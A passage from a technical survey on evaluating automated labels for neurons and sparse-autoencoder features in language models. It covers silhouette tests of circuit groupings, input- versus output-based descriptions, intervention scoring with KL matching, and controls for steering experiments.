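silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average scores for five of the circuits. The year-comparison circuit has only one expert group of attention heads, so the score can't be calculated for it.

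| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups always scored higher than random ones, and the machines' groups scored in between or about the same as the experts'. Groupings with higher silhouettes also tended to agree more with the experts', with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74 on four circuits but only 0.03 on Pythia. Results varied considerably between runs, so the silhouette can be used to choose the most coherent grouping from several runs. The best acronym groupings from both systems scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16.

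The test has two important gaps. Unimportant heads may look alike, because swapping two heads that barely affect the output changes little even if they do different jobs. The test also ignores the wording of the labels, so the silhouette score would be the same if Claude had grouped the name movers correctly but called them verb detectors. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

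### From known cases to unknown features

Khan and colleagues directly tested whether results on artificial networks carry over to natural ones. They ran their agent on ten components of a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers, and three people rated the descriptions. The study that identified the circuit appeared after the models' reported training cutoffs.

| Model | Description quality, artificial circuits | Correct descriptions, natural circuit |
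|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 of 10 |

Gemini gave the best descriptions on the artificial circuits but did worst on the natural one. It often assumed that components whose activity correlated with the answer also caused it, and the natural circuit included components chosen to expose this mistake. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank models reliably, but they show that a model can score well on artificial circuits and still do poorly on a natural one.

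Failure on known cases is more informative than success. An explainer that calls road transport "ground transportation" when the evidence is clear will probably make similar mistakes on real features, where the evidence is messier. Success deserves more weight when the model can't have read the answer, the wrong alternatives are close to the right one, and the known cases come from the same kind of network as the unknown ones. Even then, success supports only the kind of claim the test covered.

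*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results depend on whether a claim is about what a feature detects or how it affects the model's output. The researchers reversed the usual task by giving agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asking them to find the best feature for it among 131,072 in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. They then compared the agents' choices with features that experts had selected. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100, and the experts' features 98.9, on how well a feature separated texts that express the concept from other texts, including near misses such as English text about Portuguese. The scores were 31.5 and 57.8 for how far strengthening the feature pushed the model's output towards the concept.

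## Does the label describe what the feature does?

A label can describe what a feature detects or how it influences the output, and these can differ. For example, "Portuguese text" could mean that Portuguese text activates the feature (an input claim), that the feature makes the model write Portuguese (an output claim), or both. Most labels don't specify which, and most explainers are given evidence only for the input claim.

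One feature in Gemma 2 2B shows how much a feature's inputs and output can differ. A blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, lists "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening" as the inputs that activate it most. The tokens most associated with its output are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". An explainer given only activating texts labelled it "References to political events and milestones", which roughly fits the inputs but is wrong about the output. The feature seems to help the model write phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day", so someone who strengthened it to get more text about politics would probably get more text about dates.

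### Testing GPT-4's labels both ways

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested both claims on labels that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL neurons earlier that year. They read the input claim strictly, to mean that the neuron is active on all text that fits the label and on no other text. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8.

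To test whether a neuron was active on all text that fitted its label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each one in a sentence. To test whether the neuron was active only on such text, the researchers searched a large collection of text for places where it was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the active words fitted the label. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50, so about a third of the text that fitted a label didn't activate the neuron, and half of the activating text didn't fit the label. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence but active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

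The error rates are worrying because these were GPT-4's best labels by its own scoring, but they are partly due to the strict test. The test counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had seen only texts with strong activations. Some labels were also too vague for an "all and only" test. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's data contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks.

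Huang and colleagues tested the output claim by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the model correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers copy a neuron's activation from the first run into the second. If the neuron carries the year in this task, the model should then complete the second prompt with 2001.

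They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, with tasks such as converting units, choosing a verb tense and naming capitals. They mostly swapped groups of neurons, because they never found a task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. For each concept, they chose the neurons in a layer whose labels matched the concept and scored highest. They compared these with random neurons and with neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely in the test texts.

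Neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random ones, except in the tasks with numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons chosen by activation had far more effect than either. In the first layer, the best 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect, so the tasks could reveal a difference. Like the labels, this method relied on what activated the neurons rather than on their effects. The result therefore shows that GPT-4's labels had lost most of the useful information, not that inputs are useless for predicting effects. However, choosing by activation also had the advantage of using the test texts themselves.

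Later researchers labelled autoencoder features instead of neurons, based some labels on a feature's effects, and controlled how strongly they intervened.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues developed a score for output claims, which works as follows:

1. The researchers take 40 passages in which the feature is active and cut each one off at the first token that activates it. Ten passages are for the explainer and 30 are for scoring.
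2. They strengthen the feature at the end of the explainer's passages and list the next tokens whose probability rises most. The explainer uses these lists to write a short label, such as "numbers".
3. The subject model continues each scoring passage by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened.
4. The scorer reads each text followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers record how probable it finds the label as the next words.
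5. The score is the average difference between the two log-probabilities:

score = average of [ln p(label | strengthened text) − ln p(label | normal text)]

If the label has a probability of 0.001 after the normal text and 0.004 after the strengthened text, the score is the difference in log probability, which is ln 4, or about 1.39. The scorer predicts the label from the text, but Bayes' rule relates this to predicting the text from the label. If the scorer's probabilities are consistent, the score equals how much the label raises the log probability of the strengthened text, minus how much it raises the log probability of the normal text.

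A very strong intervention can make the model repeat one word whatever the prompt, and that effect is trivially easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at the same strength, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) is the probability that the next token is t without the intervention, and q(t) is the probability with it. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. If two tokens start at 50% each and the intervention moves them to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.22.

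In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, real labels scored higher than shuffled ones, and features from the trained autoencoder scored higher than features from a random one. The score also picked up features that input-based scores miss. For example, one feature promotes words about reputation, but its input label has a detection score of only 0.6. The feature is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and describing those places would require working out why the word is likely, which is much harder than describing the feature's effect.

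Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores in this layer, so features with poor input labels tended to have effects that were easier to explain. The two scores applied to different labels, one written from activating texts and the other from effects, so the correlation doesn't mean that a label that is accurate about inputs tends to be wrong about outputs. The scores had little correlation in the early layers, where all the intervention scores were low, or in layer 41, near the output.

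### Labels written from effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, use two methods to label features from their effects on the model's output. Vocabulary projection rescales the feature's direction and multiplies it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for each possible next token. The explainer receives the tokens with the highest and lowest results. This doesn't require running the model on any text, but it ignores how the layers between the feature and the output change the feature's effect. TokenChange includes those layers by running the model on 32 random passages with the feature held at a high value, then listing the tokens whose scores change most.

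Both methods take little computation. For the neuron-layer features of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers estimate that finding activating texts takes 140 to 400 times as much, even with a fairly small collection of text.

The labels were tested in two ways. In the input test, a model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five unrelated ones. The label passes if the first five have a higher average activation. In the output test, a judge sees three sets of texts, one written with the feature strengthened or suppressed and two written with other, randomly chosen features changed in the same way. The label passes if the judge uses it to pick the right set, and guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test for three groups of autoencoder features. The 95% margins of error are at most two to three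 percentage points.

| Label based on | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP: input / output | GPT-2 Small, residual: input / output | GPT-2 Small, MLP: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| All three sources, one new label | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
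| All three labels joined together | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

(MLP features come from the output of a layer's neurons, and residual features from the running total that each layer adds to.)

Labels based on activating texts did much better on the input test, as expected. Output-based labels did only slightly better on the output test, and no better for GPT-2's residual features. The difference was clearer for Gemma 2 2B's residual features, where labels from vocabulary projection passed 56.5% of the time and labels from activating texts passed 49.2%. Even the best pass rates in the table are only modestly above the 33% expected from guessing, so many labels either described the features' effects poorly or described effects too subtle for the judge to notice.

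Combining the sources helped most on the input test, where the pass rate rose by 6 to 16 points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer, more informative labels may make it easier to write a sentence with at least one activating token. On the output test, combining them improved on the best single source by at most about three points, and not at all for GPT-2's MLP features.

Joining the three finished labels gave worse input results than the activating-text label alone, probably because the model writing the test sentences didn't separate the parts about inputs from the rest. A label such as "active on names of events; promotes units of time" would avoid this problem, and researchers could test each half separately.

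The researchers also compared activating-text and projection labels for 100 Gemma features whose labels had passed the tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, such as events and units of time. For another 23%, the projection label was a more general version of the activating-text label. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. Because the comparison covered only labels that passed, it can't show how often the two kinds of label disagree across a whole dictionary.

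Output-based labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature when none are known. The team took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and tried about 1,600 prompts on each, based on the feature's output label and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the residual features and 9.1% of the MLP features. With so many prompts per feature, some features might also have activated on unrelated text. Only 12% of the successes involved sentences written to fit the label, while 73% involved a single token after the marker that begins a document.

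### Why activations don't determine effects

Guo and colleagues proved that data from ordinary text doesn't generally determine what an intervention will do. In one of their examples, two activations are always equal in ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. Changing the first activation alone therefore has no effect, but a regression of the output on it gives a slope of 1, which suggests that raising it by 1 would raise the output by 1. The same limitation applies to any score based only on ordinary text, including a detection score.

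Their October 2026 study also tests a better way to predict effects. It multiplies the planned change in the activations by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. The researchers compared this with the regression method on four models. When they removed single features, the gradient method correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of the cases where it changed, while the regression was right in 17–35%. The regression scored so low partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Many of the removed features were active only on earlier tokens, and the regression used only the last token.

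The gradient is reliable only for moderate changes in a feature's activation. When the researchers strengthened features to their highest recorded activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect almost every time. At five times that level, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. Templeton's team held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, so the resulting text identifying the model as the bridge is weak evidence about what the feature does at normal strength.

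### When the intervention works but the label is wrong

A strong intervention can also produce text that the model would never normally write. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues doubled their usual maximum strength, a feature labelled as related to purchasing made Gemma write "purchase" over and over. A judge could easily match that text to the label, but it is little evidence of what the feature contributes to a normal sentence. Across 800 features, the higher strength produced more nonsense but similar results. The output test therefore doesn't penalise nonsense, which is why the researchers kept the lower strengths.

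An intervention can also produce the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has three activations and outputs the sum of the second and third. On input A the activations are (2, 0, 1), and on input B they are (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first activation distinguishes the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero on both inputs, so the difference comes only from the third.

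Suppose a researcher thinks the direction (1, 1, 0) is responsible and copies A's component along it into B. B's activations become (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as on input A. This works by moving information from the unused first activation into the inactive second one, yet it appears to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Copying the activations one at a time reveals the mistake, because only the third changes the output, raising it from 0 to 1.

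Several features can also share an effect. If ten features promote units of time, the label "units of time" could pass the output test for all of them, because the random features used as alternatives rarely promote the same words. The test would be harder if the alternatives were similar features, like those discrimination scoring uses for inputs. Shared effects can also make a correct label look wrong, because removing one feature may change nothing if the others compensate.

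Finally, several labels can fit the same effect. For the feature that promotes "week" and "month", the explainer's output-based label includes both units of time and the claim that the feature probably concerns scheduling or planning. A judge could pick the right texts from the units of time alone, so a correct choice would not support the claim about planning. To test that claim, researchers could compare passages about planning a meeting with passages about the dates of past elections. If the feature promotes units of time equally in both, researchers should remove the claim about planning from the label.

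### Controls for interventions

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by changing one part of the experiment:

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Leave every feature unchanged but run the rest of the procedure | The autoencoder's reconstruction error caused the effect. |
| Use a random direction or feature at the same strength | Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. |
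| Shuffle the labels | The scorer would accept almost any label. |
| Use an activation value that occurs in ordinary text | The effect appears only when the feature is unnaturally strong. |
| Measure unrelated outputs | The intervention changes much more than the label describes. |
| Intervene on other possible routes | The effect came from a route the model doesn't normally use. |

The first control matters because reconstructions are imperfect, so researchers who replace the model's activations with a reconstruction change the model before they edit any feature. Researchers usually correct for this by adding the reconstruction error back, which makes the new activations h′ = h + D(z′ − z). Here h is the original list of activations, D contains the features' directions, and z and z′ are the features' strengths before and after the edit. If the strengths don't change, h′ equals h. The correction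 removes the reconstruction error from the comparison, but h′ may still be a state the model couldn't reach on its own.

Researchers can give a random direction the same strength as the feature by matching either its length or its effect on the output, measured as KL divergence. Comparing the feature with a random direction of the same length tests whether the feature matters more than other directions, but the random direction may barely change the output. Matching KL divergence instead makes the overall change equally large, which better tests whether the label describes the particular kind of change. Paulo et al. and Gur-Arieh et al. match KL divergence. *FADE*'s faithfulness measure also tests effects, but its scores depend on the range of strengths the researchers choose.

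### Which claims need an intervention

Someone who uses a label to search for passages about insurance fraud, or to monitor when a feature is active, only needs evidence about which inputs activate the feature. The feature could be a good detector even if it had no effect on the output. For these uses, money is better spent on testing the label against similar texts that don't activate the feature than on steering experiments.

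Using a feature for steering requires testing it with an intervention, preferably at the strength and on the kind of text that people will use in practice. If suppressing the fraud feature works on customers' chats without serious side effects, the feature is useful for steering, even if it works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Explaining why the unmodified chatbot helped with a particular fraud is harder. The feature must have been active in that conversation, and removing that activation should change the answer as the label predicts. If nothing changes, the researchers need to test other features that might have the same effect. If the answer changes, they still need to check that the intervention affected the computation that produced the original answer.
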